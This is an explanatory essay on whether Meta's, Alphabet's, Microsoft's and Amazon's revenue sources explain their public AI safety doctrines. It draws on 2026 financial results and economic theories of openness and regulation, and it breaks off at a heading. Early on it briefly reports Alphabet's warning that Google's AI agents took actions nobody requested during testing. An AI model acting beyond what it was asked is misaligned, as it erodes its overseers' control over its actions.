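# Do business models explain Big Tech companies' AI safety doctrines?

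## What does it mean to say that a business model explains a safety doctrine?

Large technology companies disagree publicly about what makes advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Meta has argued that AI models are safer when anyone can download them. Google has urged caution about releasing the most capable models that way. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calls for containment, which means keeping powerful AI within enforceable technical, corporate and legal limits. The three companies draw on much the same research and compete to hire the same specialists, but they make money in different ways, and each one's view of safety tends to suit how it makes money.

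A company's *safety doctrine* is its stated public view of what makes advanced AI dangerous and what people should do about it. The *business-model thesis* is the claim that this doctrine follows from how the company makes money. A warning about a danger is not yet a doctrine, because it leaves the remedy open. In October 2026, for example, Alphabet warned investors that Google's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

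Much of the disagreement over remedies concerns a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, subject to a licence. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface (API). The choice between open weights and hosting is hardest for a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

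Control over the servers is both a safety measure and a source of income, which makes a company's motives hard to infer. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. It can also charge for every request. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over every copy that other people hold. Those people can inspect the model, keep their data on their own machines, and keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or closes down.

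### How the four companies earn their money

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $59.4 billion of $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The table below covers Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon for the following quarter, which ended on September 30, 2026. Meta's total comes from Meta (2026) and its advertising revenue from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Alphabet's total and cloud figure come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its advertising figure from 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Microsoft's figures come from its *FY27 Q1* release, except for Azure, which is in Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amazon's figures come from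 Amazon (2026), except for advertising, which is in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

| Company | Total revenue | Advertising | Cloud (computing power and software over the internet) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $64.6bn | $63.1bn (98%) | No separate figure | $1.5bn (2%): paid messaging, subscriptions, glasses and headsets |
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | $82.0bn (64%) | $30.7bn (24%) | $14.9bn (12%): mainly subscriptions, app sales and devices |
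| Microsoft | $92.3bn | Growth rate only: up 12% | $63.9bn (69%), including $33.2bn from Azure | $28.4bn (31%): Windows, Xbox, devices, search advertising and other products |
| Amazon | $201.9bn | $19.6bn (10%) | $46.0bn (23%) | $136.3bn (68%): mainly retail, services to sellers and subscriptions |

Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The figures in the cloud column aren't fully comparable because Microsoft's includes subscriptions to its office software. Azure, which rents out computing power, is a closer match for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

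We can judge how important a business is to a company by its profit and growth as well as its revenue. AWS brought in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales, but Amazon reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income, or 63%. That makes Amazon mostly a cloud company by operating income, although it is mostly a shop by sales. The difference is smaller at Alphabet, where cloud supplied 24% of revenue and about 27% of operating income. But Xinhua reported that Alphabet's cloud revenue grew by 103% in a year while Google's other services grew by 11%, and managers may well care more about future sources of income than current ones.

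Big Tech companies' shares in other AI companies complicate matters further. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and part of SpaceX. It booked a gain of $99.03 billion on such holdings in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.66 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

A company's *commercial position* therefore includes what it must buy or build and whom it competes with, as well as what it sells. Meta sells advertising, but it also buys a good deal of AI from other companies. On the second-quarter call, its finance chief, Susan Li, named outside cloud services and "third-party AI token costs" (charges for using other firms' models) among the reasons for Meta's rising expenses. Amazon listed Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements. By the end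 of September, Alphabet had committed to $924.4 billion in future purchases, which Rijo reported include chips, servers and electricity. Sums of that size give a company strong reasons to prefer some AI rules over others, even before its AI turns a profit.

### Three strengths of the thesis

People can mean quite different things when they say that a business model explains a doctrine, and different evidence would count against each claim.

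The strong version of the thesis is that a company's commercial interest determines its doctrine. It implies that any competent management running Meta's advertising business would arrive at Meta's doctrine, and that the doctrine would change if the business did. This claim is easy to refute, because it would fail if two companies in the same commercial position had opposite doctrines, or if a company kept its doctrine after its source of income changed.

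A moderate version of the claim is that commercial interest makes companies more likely to adopt some doctrines. Companies whose business model would profit from a doctrine would then adopt it more often than companies with other business models. A single exception doesn't refute this, just as one healthy smoker doesn't show that smoking is harmless, but a single confirming case gives it little support. The claim is about a pattern, and with only four companies, any pattern will rest on few cases.

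In the weak version, a company's interests determine which sincere views it promotes and publishes, but not what its employees believe. A firm with thousands of researchers will probably employ some who think open release makes AI safer and others who think it reckless. Managers decide who speaks for the company, which papers and essays appear under its name, and who gets promoted to positions where their opinions matter, so the public hears one doctrine from people who believe it.

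We can rarely tell the moderate version from the weak one from public statements alone, since under both we would expect doctrines to lean towards the company's interest. Evidence from inside the company, or from earlier years, can help. If an executive argued for a doctrine long before joining a company that profits from it, the company did not create the belief, although it may have hired the executive because of it. If employees hold a wide range of views and only the convenient ones reach the public, that is selection. None of the three versions requires cynicism, since even under the strong one a chief executive might come to believe completely in whatever the business needs.

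### What a company says, releases and lobbies for

A company acts on AI safety in at least three ways: it makes statements, releases or withholds models, and lobbies governments. The business-model thesis is mainly about the statements. The company's release decisions and lobbying show whether it is willing to act on those statements even when doing so hurts its business.

Statements are easy to make and can stay vague. On the July 2026 call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work), "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we're focused on distributing it widely". A company could do that by publishing model weights or by putting a hosted assistant into an app that billions of people use. Muse Spark 1.1, the model Zuckerberg promoted on the same call, was available to outside developers through Meta's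 new public API. Classing his statement as support for open weights would therefore read too much into it.

A release is harder to misrepresent, because the weights are either available or not. It is also harder to reverse, since a company cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. But releases are an imperfect guide to doctrine. A company may withhold a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, because it wants to charge for it, or because the model is not good enough to release. It may also publish the weights of small models, withhold those of its best model, and call this approach open.

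Lobbying differs again because it concerns rules that would also bind competitors. A company can call for regulation in speeches while opposing a bill that would regulate it, either directly or through a trade association. It can also support a rule that would cost it little to follow but cost its rivals a lot.

When what a company says, does and lobbies for diverge, the divergence is evidence. If a company warns that open frontier weights are dangerous and keeps its own weights private, yet lobbies against any restriction on publishing them, its doctrine would look more like a description of its product than a view about safety. A company that gave up a profitable release because of its stated view would count against the strong version of the thesis, but only if we could establish that the release would have been profitable.

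### What a fair test needs

It is easy to explain a safety doctrine by a company's business after the fact, because large companies have so many interests that almost any doctrine will suit one of them. Amazon, for example, runs a shop, sells advertising, rents out computing power, resells other firms' models and owns part of Anthropic. If Amazon praised open-weight models, a critic could say that free models bring paying customers to its servers. If it warned against them, the critic could point to its stake in Anthropic, which charges for access to hosted models. If it stayed neutral, the critic could say that this suits Bedrock, its service for running AI models, which Amazon advertises as offering both "frontier and open weight models". Recent additions to Bedrock include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Because the critic could explain any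 of these positions, they learn nothing about Amazon by explaining the one it takes.

A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that a company has five separate interests, and that each has an even chance of favouring any given doctrine. Even if interest had no influence on doctrine at all, the chance that at least one of the five would fit is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a fit as evidence:

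odds after = odds before × P(fit | thesis true) / P(fit | thesis false)

If the thesis guarantees a fit, the last term is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, so the odds in favour of the thesis hardly change. Suppose instead that someone names a single interest in advance, and that the doctrine would match it nine times in ten if the thesis were true and five times in ten if it were false. A match then multiplies the odds by 1.8, and three independent matches multiply them by nearly 6. These numbers are invented, but a match is stronger evidence when the interest is picked beforehand than when it is picked afterwards.

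One way to test the thesis fairly is to fix a prediction beforehand. The prediction has to specify which business interest counts, which statement or release it concerns, and what result would count as a failure. The choice of interest matters because a forecaster who goes by revenue in Amazon's accounts would start from a different business than one who goes by profit. For past events, the nearest substitute is a prediction that somebody wrote down at the time, or one that follows from general economics without knowledge of the case.

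A change in the business offers another test. If a company starts to sell something new while its leaders stay the same, the thesis implies that its doctrine should shift toward the new interest, either with the change in plans or after it. The timing matters because beliefs can also shape the business. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that Meta's approach to superintelligence reflected the right values and that he expected a very strong business to follow. A company that built its products around its convictions would show the same match between doctrine and income as one that changed its convictions to suit its products. The weakness of this test is that other conditions rarely stay the same. New rivals, stronger models and new laws may arrive in the same year as the new product, and they could also explain a shift in doctrine.

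One can also compare companies, ideally when they answer the same question at the same time, as when a government asks for comments on a proposed rule. If business models explain safety doctrines, companies with similar commercial positions should give similar answers, and companies with different positions should give different ones. It helps to classify the answers before looking at who wrote them. Comparison is difficult because Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon differ in their leaders, their history and the strength of their models as well as in how they make money. A case supports the business-model explanation only if one would have expected a different answer based on these other factors.

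### An interested party can be right

Even if a company passes all of these tests and its doctrine does follow from its interest, the doctrine may still be true. A maker of smoke alarms, for example, profits from the true belief that house fires are deadly. Judging a claim by where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A company's interest in a doctrine does reduce the weight of its word. If the company would have endorsed the doctrine whether or not it was true, the endorsement carries no information and should leave a listener neither more nor less confident. It would count as evidence against the doctrine only if there were some reason to think that companies profit more from false doctrines than from true ones. Statements that cut against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, but there are fewer of them than there seem to be. Alphabet's warning about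 its own agents seems to be one, but listed companies have legal reasons to disclose their risks.

A company's commercial interests can even push it towards accurate beliefs about safety. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told investors in October 2026 that "earning trust through agent safety and security" was helping to turn the company's innovation into growing adoption. A supplier whose customers leave after an accident has reason to learn what causes accidents. Liability can have the same effect. Xinhua reported that Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to settle claims by US states over social media and teenagers' mental health. The prospect of such charges gives a company reason to find out about harm early, but also to deny it in public.

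The arguments for a doctrine therefore need to be judged separately from the motives of whoever makes them. Meta's advertising business has no bearing on whether outside researchers find more faults in a model when they have its weights. Equally, proof that open-weight models were safer would not settle whether Meta had praised them for that reason.

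## How could commercial interest shape what a company says about safety?

Economists' theories suggest several ways a company's income could influence its safety doctrine. In some, executives work out which view of AI safety would be most profitable and then promote it. In others, the convenient view spreads without anyone planning it, because of whom the company hires, what its staff would rather not hear, or what its customers will pay for. Most of these theories predate the current dispute over AI safety, so they couldn't have been tailored to it, which makes them a good source of the advance predictions that a fair test needs.

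### Making a complement cheap

Two products, such as cars and petrol, are complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, the software developer Joel Spolsky argued that a technology company gains when its product's complement becomes a commodity, meaning that many competitors sell interchangeable versions at the lowest price they can sustain. Companies therefore try to commoditize their complements. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other firms could make add-in cards for it, and cheap cards helped to sell computers. Microsoft supplied IBM's operating system but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Competition among these manufacturers drove down the price of computers, which raised demand for the operating system.

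Publishing a model's weights can have a similar effect, because anyone with suitable servers can offer the model and compete on price. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites open weights as one important factor in the falling cost of language models.

An invented example shows who gains when a company publishes a model's weights. Suppose a company charges merchants $4 per video to make short advertisements with its AI model, which costs $1 per video to run. A separate advertising company makes $3 in profit from showing each video. It then publishes the weights of a good model it built for its own use, spending $100 million a year on preparation and support. Other firms host the model, the price of access falls to $1.20 per video, and merchants make twice as many videos.

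| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Price of model access per video | $4.00 | $1.20 |
| Videos per year | 100 million | 200 million |
| Advertising company's profit from showing videos | $300m | $600m |
| Advertising company's cost of release | None | $100m |
| Advertising company's net profit | $300m | $500m |
| Model seller's profit | $300m | $40m at most |

The advertising company gains $200 million a year, and the model seller loses at least $260 million. But this depends on how strongly merchants respond to the lower price. The advertising company needs about 33 million extra videos to recover the cost of the release, and would lose $40 million if it got only 20 million.

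The result also depends on what else the advertising company sells. Suppose it had been selling access to its own model at $4 and held half the market. Releasing the weights would cut its profit from model access from $150 million to $20 million, leaving an overall gain of only $70 million. If it had held the whole market, the release would cost it $60 million overall. An advertising company that also sells model access can therefore lose its reason to publish weights.

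If a cloud company keeps 30 cents of the $1 running cost as profit from renting out the servers, its profit doubles from $30 million to $60 million, no matter who made the model. But it gains nothing if merchants run the extra work on their own machines. If it also owns a fifth of the model seller, its share of the seller's lost profit is at least $52 million, more than the $30 million it gains from the servers.

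Companies may also commoditize a complement to protect themselves. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that develops Spolsky's idea, describes companies that encourage competition in a neighbouring part of their industry to prevent a monopoly there. An advertising company that relies on other firms' models might publish weights to stop a supplier from raising prices later, even if the release brought in no extra advertising.

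The theory does not clearly explain all of Spolsky's own examples. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, yet it promoted Java, which let software run on any company's hardware and so helped turn Sun's own product into a commodity. Spolsky attributed this to Sun's hatred of Microsoft. Netscape's decision to publish its browser's code fits the theory, but he conceded that its managers may simply have gone along with their developers, whose plan happened to suit the company.

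Sellers of model access don't always gain from secrecy either. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a developer that chooses its fee and its degree of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Openness here means the information, tools and rights that a developer makes public. It helps customers adapt the developer's model, but it also helps them switch to the competitor's. What pays best depends on how much customers learn that is useful only with the first model:

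- If they learn little, keeping them would cost too much, so the developer opens up fully and charges a high fee until they leave.
- If they learn somewhat more, it restricts openness to keep them.
- If they learn a great deal, it cuts its fee and opens up again, though only partly.

Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. The fact that a company selling models favours openness is therefore weak evidence against the thesis that business models explain safety doctrines.

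These incentives explain why a company releases model weights better than they explain what it says about safety. A company could publish weights to make a complement to its products cheaper and never mention safety. It needs a safety argument once critics call the release dangerous and governments consider restricting it. If commercial interest shapes safety claims in this way, we would expect the company to argue hardest that openness is safe when restrictions seem most likely.

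### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit by raising its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable even if every rival survives. One of their examples was a compulsory product standard, which may shut out competitors while costing the company that backs it almost nothing.

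The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the sponsor's average cost. For a dominant company with many small rivals, and with its own output unchanged, their analysis implies:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + e / ((1 − m) × s))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and m is the dominant company's market share. The term e measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and s measures how strongly rivals expand. If the company has half the market, e is 1 and s is 2, the fraction is one half, so a rule that adds $10 to rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $5. The dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than $5 per unit. If all customers would leave at the slightest price rise, the company gains nothing.

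Safety rules for AI can also impose a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A testing programme that costs $20 million per model would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Some rules might be impossible for a competitor to follow. For example, a company that had already published a model's weights could not comply with an order to withdraw the model.

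But unequal costs don't prove a selfish motive. Any rule against a dangerous practice costs the firms that engage in it the most, and a rule that large developers can easily afford may still prevent harm. Better evidence would come from a choice between two rules that protect the public equally well. If a company supports the one that burdens its rivals and opposes the one that burdens itself, safety alone doesn't explain its choice.

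### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians can't easily defend a rule whose only purpose is to help one company against another. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such a rule might pass anyway. When American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

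The theory adds a coalition to Salop and Scheffman's account. One group supports a rule for moral reasons and gives it a public justification, while another supports it out of self-interest and contributes money and political effort. The two groups don't need to coordinate or even like each other.

An outsider can sometimes tell the two groups apart by what they want in the rule. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), observed that self-interested supporters usually care about a rule's details, while the moral group may care more about its principle. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and just as much drinking. His best example was a 1977 US law that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental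 groups welcomed the law, as did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states. A plain limit on emissions would have let plants comply by buying cleaner coal from the west.

Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI. They could set a limit on the harm a model may cause and let developers decide how to meet it, or they could require developers to keep powerful models on monitored servers. Safety campaigners might accept either, but a company that rents out monitored servers has a reason to prefer the server requirement.

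Opponents of a safety rule can form the same kind of alliance. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026, model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations jointly argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. Some signatories presumably cared about openness for its own sake, and others stood to sell more computing power. The theory provides no way to separate these groups by their signatures, and a company may belong to both if it believes in a cause that also makes it money.

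Sometimes a company or trade group makes the moral argument itself. Yandle described how American corn growers defended a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, by pointing to the fuel's climate benefits. Their motive looked doubtful because they began citing global warming when members of Congress were attacking the subsidy. A company deserves the same suspicion if it starts warning of a danger just when it needs protection from competitors.

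*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which another regulatory economist applied the theory to their own years in government, concluded that the alliance is universal but that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A self-interested company might therefore keep asking for the same rule while changing its stated reason, for example from preventing misuse to protecting national security. The business-model thesis would then predict the company's demands better than its arguments.

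### Selection and motivated belief

The weak version of the business-model thesis relies on selection, whose effects multiply with each round of promotion. Suppose a company's researchers are evenly divided over open release. If those whose view suits the business are twice as likely to win promotion at each of three steps, they will outnumber the others by eight to one at the top, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

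Van den Steen (2010) modelled this process in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*. Shared beliefs can arise, often unintentionally, because firms screen applicants, because applicants choose firms they agree with, and because managers direct what employees learn together. In an earlier version of the paper, Van den Steen argued that people sort themselves this way because, when results depend on good decisions, they want colleagues who share their assumptions and whom they therefore expect to decide correctly. The model implies that shared beliefs should be strongest among the most important employees and should survive staff turnover.

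But this process selects for agreement with the manager, whatever the manager believes. It supports the business-model thesis only if something first matches managers' beliefs to the business. For example, a board might appoint a chief executive whose views suit its plans, or companies might fail if their leaders' beliefs lose them money. Otherwise, selection would spread a founder's unprofitable beliefs as easily as profitable ones.

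Unlike selection, motivated belief changes people's minds. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) reviewed experiments in which people adjusted their opinions too little after bad news about their own intelligence or looks, but closer to correctly after good news. In another experiment, people's predictions of a future price depended on whether they stood to gain from a high or low price, even though they were paid for accuracy.

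Bénabou modeled how such beliefs spread in a group working on a joint project. Everyone receives the same news about the project's prospects. When the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or ignore it, stay hopeful and carry on. If colleagues who carry on make the outcome worse for everyone, the truth becomes more painful to face, and denial spreads. If their persistence still helps the others, as it might in a sports team, the news hurts less and each member has less reason to deny it.

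In the harmful case, the same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − q) × (H − L) < d × (−L)

Here q is the chance of good news, H is the project's value after good news, L is its value after bad news, which is negative, and d is the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. Suppose news is good four times in five and the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the condition holds if d is above 0.4. Both outcomes are then possible, as long as members care neither too little nor too much about staying hopeful.

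The model implies that denial is most likely where people's fortunes are closely tied together and they can't easily leave. At Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. The model also implies that realism or denial tends to spread from leaders to staff, because a manager's mistake can put workers out of a job, while a worker's mistake rarely hurts the manager as much. Bénabou thought collective delusion was especially likely around new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster. He was thinking largely of finance, but the description fits frontier AI.

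Motivated belief should make a company underestimate the dangers of its own strategy. A company that publishes weights would underestimate the misuse of open models, and one that hosts its models would underestimate the danger of a few firms controlling them. There is less evidence of motivated belief in organisations than in individuals, and in 2013 Bénabou relied mainly on case studies and official investigations. One study he cited found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than outsiders to buy homes for themselves at the peak of the US housing bubble, which suggests they believed what they were telling investors.

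Organisations can guard against motivated belief by protecting dissenters. Bénabou argued that they benefit from doing this before bad news arrives, because once it does, everyone may prefer not to hear it. A company where employees can safely challenge its safety doctrine is probably less prone to motivated belief.

### Customers who pay for safety

So far, commercial interest has mostly worked against candour, but paying customers can have the opposite effect. Tsoy (2026, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*) modelled one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add safety training of their own before competing for customers.

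Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / Nᵝ

where N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost of imperfect training, and β describes how quickly more data reduces it. The provider's data improves every firm's model, though each firm's own data is more relevant to its tasks. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the firms money and it can claim part of the savings through a higher fee.

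Tsoy's main result is that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little. In another invented example, accidents cost five firms $10 million each, and $20 million of extra training by the provider would halve those losses, saving $25 million. If the provider can claim only half of that saving, it receives $12.5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't invest, even though the firms together would gain by paying for the training.

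The model also supports a safety argument against open weights, which a company that earns fees from hosted models could make sincerely. A firm that switches to an open model generally gets less safety training in total, because no provider is adding training that benefits every user. When open-weight models are available, firms can bargain for lower fees, but investment in hosted models stays the same. Investment also stays the same if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, though fees rise.

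Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The results also depend on the choice of equations. Most importantly, the model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay to avoid losing customers, but it has little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers. The model is also about spending on safety, so applying it to doctrine requires a further inference, that companies charging more for safer AI have a reason to talk about the kinds of safety their customers buy.

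In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The review is now mainly of historical interest, but it provides evidence of what the companies actually worked on. It considered three incentives for doing safety research. A good reputation attracts customers and talented staff, safety research can help a company comply with regulation, and some of it makes products more useful. Training models on human ratings, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

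Research on improving human feedback made up 39% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed. Only three papers in total covered risks from interactions between AI systems, new designs meant to be safe from the start, or small demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour in models. The reviewers didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these three areas to become much stronger. This fits the idea that companies favour safety research that improves their products. But 24% of the papers tried to explain the inner workings of models, which had a less obvious commercial use. The review also left out the values of leaders and staff, so we can't tell from it whether incentives or convictions explain the pattern better. It didn't cover Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

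### Where the mechanisms disagree

Commercial motives sometimes favor opposite doctrines at the same company. A cloud seller gains when customers run open-weight models on its servers, so it has a reason to praise those models as a cheap complement to its service. It would also gain from a rule that confined powerful models to monitored servers, because the rule would raise rivals' costs, so it has a reason to call unrestricted downloads dangerous. To judge which motive is stronger, it would help more to know whether the company defends a customer's right to run open models elsewhere than whether it likes open models in general.

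An advertising company that gets its AI models from other developers will probably oppose strict rules for those developers, because the rules would make the models, a complement to its advertising business, more expensive. Once the company sells access to its own models, those developers become its competitors. The same rules could then hurt them more than they hurt the company, so it might support the rules.

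Warnings about catastrophe are even harder to interpret, because commercial interests can encourage or discourage them. A company might issue them to justify rules that burden its rivals. But if its interests shape its beliefs, it would probably play down any catastrophe that its own products could cause. Customers who pay for safety care mainly about ordinary failures, so they give the company little reason to warn about catastrophe.

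How soon a company revises its safety doctrine after its business changes may show whether the doctrine came from calculation or belief. If executives chose it because it was profitable, they should revise it soon after the change. If it reflects the beliefs of the people the company hired and promoted, it should persist, perhaps for years.

The table below assigns each type of company one commercial interest. The advertising company profits from advertisements in its apps, and the cloud seller earns income from renting out servers. The search company sells advertising beside search results. People who get an answer from a chatbot may not search, so a capable AI model could replace its product. Real companies, such as Alphabet, combine these types. When two predictions in a column conflict, matching one of them supports the business-model thesis only if someone said in advance which mechanism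 would be stronger.

| Mechanism | Advertising company | Cloud seller | Search company | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a complement cheap | Calls open weights safe and publishes its best model | Welcomes open and closed models alike if they run on its servers | Warns against publishing models that could replace search, but releases smaller ones | The advertising company withholds its best model before it has model sales to protect; the cloud seller opposes open weights in general; the search company publishes its best model |
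| Raising rivals' costs | Supports safety duties that smaller apps can't afford | Supports rules that require monitored, secure servers | Supports expensive testing before anyone launches an AI answer service | The company supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals, or opposes one that would mainly burden them |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Joins open-source groups in defending the right to publish weights | Joins safety campaigners in asking for controlled access to powerful models | Joins campaigners who want slower, more cautious releases | The company keeps supporting its allies' cause after a change in the details removes its own advantage |
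| Selection and motivated belief | Plays down the misuse of published weights | Plays down the danger of a few firms controlling AI | Plays down the costs of keeping models closed | Senior staff openly dispute the doctrine and still win promotion, or the same leaders reverse it within months of a change in the business |
| Customers who pay for safety | Stresses harms that drive away users and advertisers | Stresses leaks, errors and other failures that cost business customers money | Stresses false or offensive answers that drive away users | The doctrine centres on catastrophic harms that customers would not pay to prevent |

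## Does Meta's case for open models follow from its advertising business?

Between 2023 and mid-2025, Meta was the only one of the four companies with a policy of publishing the weights of its leading models, a family called Llama. In February 2023, however, it gave the first Llama model only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use, citing the risk of misuse. The weights leaked within weeks. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, and by April 2025 it had also released Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 4. Meta made its money from advertising throughout, so advertising alone can't explain why it restricted one model and published the next. The leak, the success of ChatGPT or the strength of Meta's rivals might explain the change.

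Meta introduced its safety doctrine with Llama 2. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, quoted Meta as saying that developers and researchers could stress-test open models and fix problems "fast, as a community". OpenAI had recently turned against openness, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had called publishing AI models unwise. Meta began to call openness safe when a competitor was calling it dangerous. We would expect this timing if Meta needed a defence for something it already wanted to do, or if it sincerely believed its critics were wrong.

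Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta had defended open weights in a submission to the US government a few months earlier. The essay has separate parts on why open models are good for developers, for Meta and for the world. Its commercial reasons are mostly in the part about Meta and its safety arguments in the part about the world, so we can compare them.

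### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", so publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from spring 2025, he said that Meta had a limited number of AI chips, and that an extra chip had always earned more by improving its feeds or advertisements than it would have by serving outside developers. Meta was about to launch a paid API for Llama, but he said the price would roughly cover the cost of running it. The clearest link between advertising and openness is that Meta had few model sales to lose, because its chips were worth more to its advertising business.

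A company needs to gain something from publishing its models, even if publishing costs it little. In his essay, Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that suppliers had standardised on those designs, which raised production, lowered prices and saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped for something similar with Llama. If outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $10 billion on every $100 billion it spent.

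Zuckerberg also feared dependence on a competitor. In the essay, he wrote that one of his formative experiences was being constrained by what Apple would let Meta build on its platforms. He told Stratechery that games and apps on Facebook's platform had made up about 20% of its business around the time it went public in 2012, but that the platform had little future on phones because Apple didn't allow a platform within its own. He worried that a few sellers of closed models would gain the same power over AI products.

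This fear better explains why Meta built a model than why it published one, since a company can use its own model without releasing it. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that the decision to open source was "downstream from the decision to build it". In his essay, he argued that if only Meta used Llama, other companies would design their tools and chips around competing models, and Llama would fall behind, as closed versions of the Unix operating system had fallen behind Linux. Meta therefore needed others to adopt its model. This argument resembles the defensive reason for making a complement cheap.

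Zuckerberg said the policy depended on these benefits. When Patel asked whether he would publish a model that had cost $10 billion to develop and had passed every safety test, he replied, "As long as it's helping us". If the model became more of a product in itself, he added, publishing it would mean "commoditizing yourself". In effect, he was predicting that Meta would become less open if it started to sell its models. But he also said he would withhold a model if its capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported similar caution in July 2025, but Zuckerberg had already expressed it before Meta's business changed.

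Meta did earn something from access to Llama. Zuckerberg told Patel that he wanted cloud companies to share their revenue when they resold the model, although he didn't know how significant the sums would be. The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reported that a court filing unredacted in March 2025 confirmed such agreements. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025) reported that, according to briefs in the same lawsuit, Meta estimated in June 2024 that generative AI of all kinds would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025. That was little more than 1% of Meta's revenue of roughly $165 billion in 2024, so Zuckerberg's description of the business was broadly fair at the time. But Meta also expected AI revenue of at least $460 billion by 2035, and hoping to earn more of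 this by selling models would give it less reason to keep giving them away.

In the same passage of the essay, Zuckerberg applied the business-model thesis to his competitors. He wrote that several closed providers, which he didn't name, lobbied governments against open source partly because it threatened their revenue. Anyone who discounts their warnings for that reason has a similar reason to discount Meta's reassurances. Meta had less to lose from openness than they did, but it expected openness to save it money.

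### Four safety arguments

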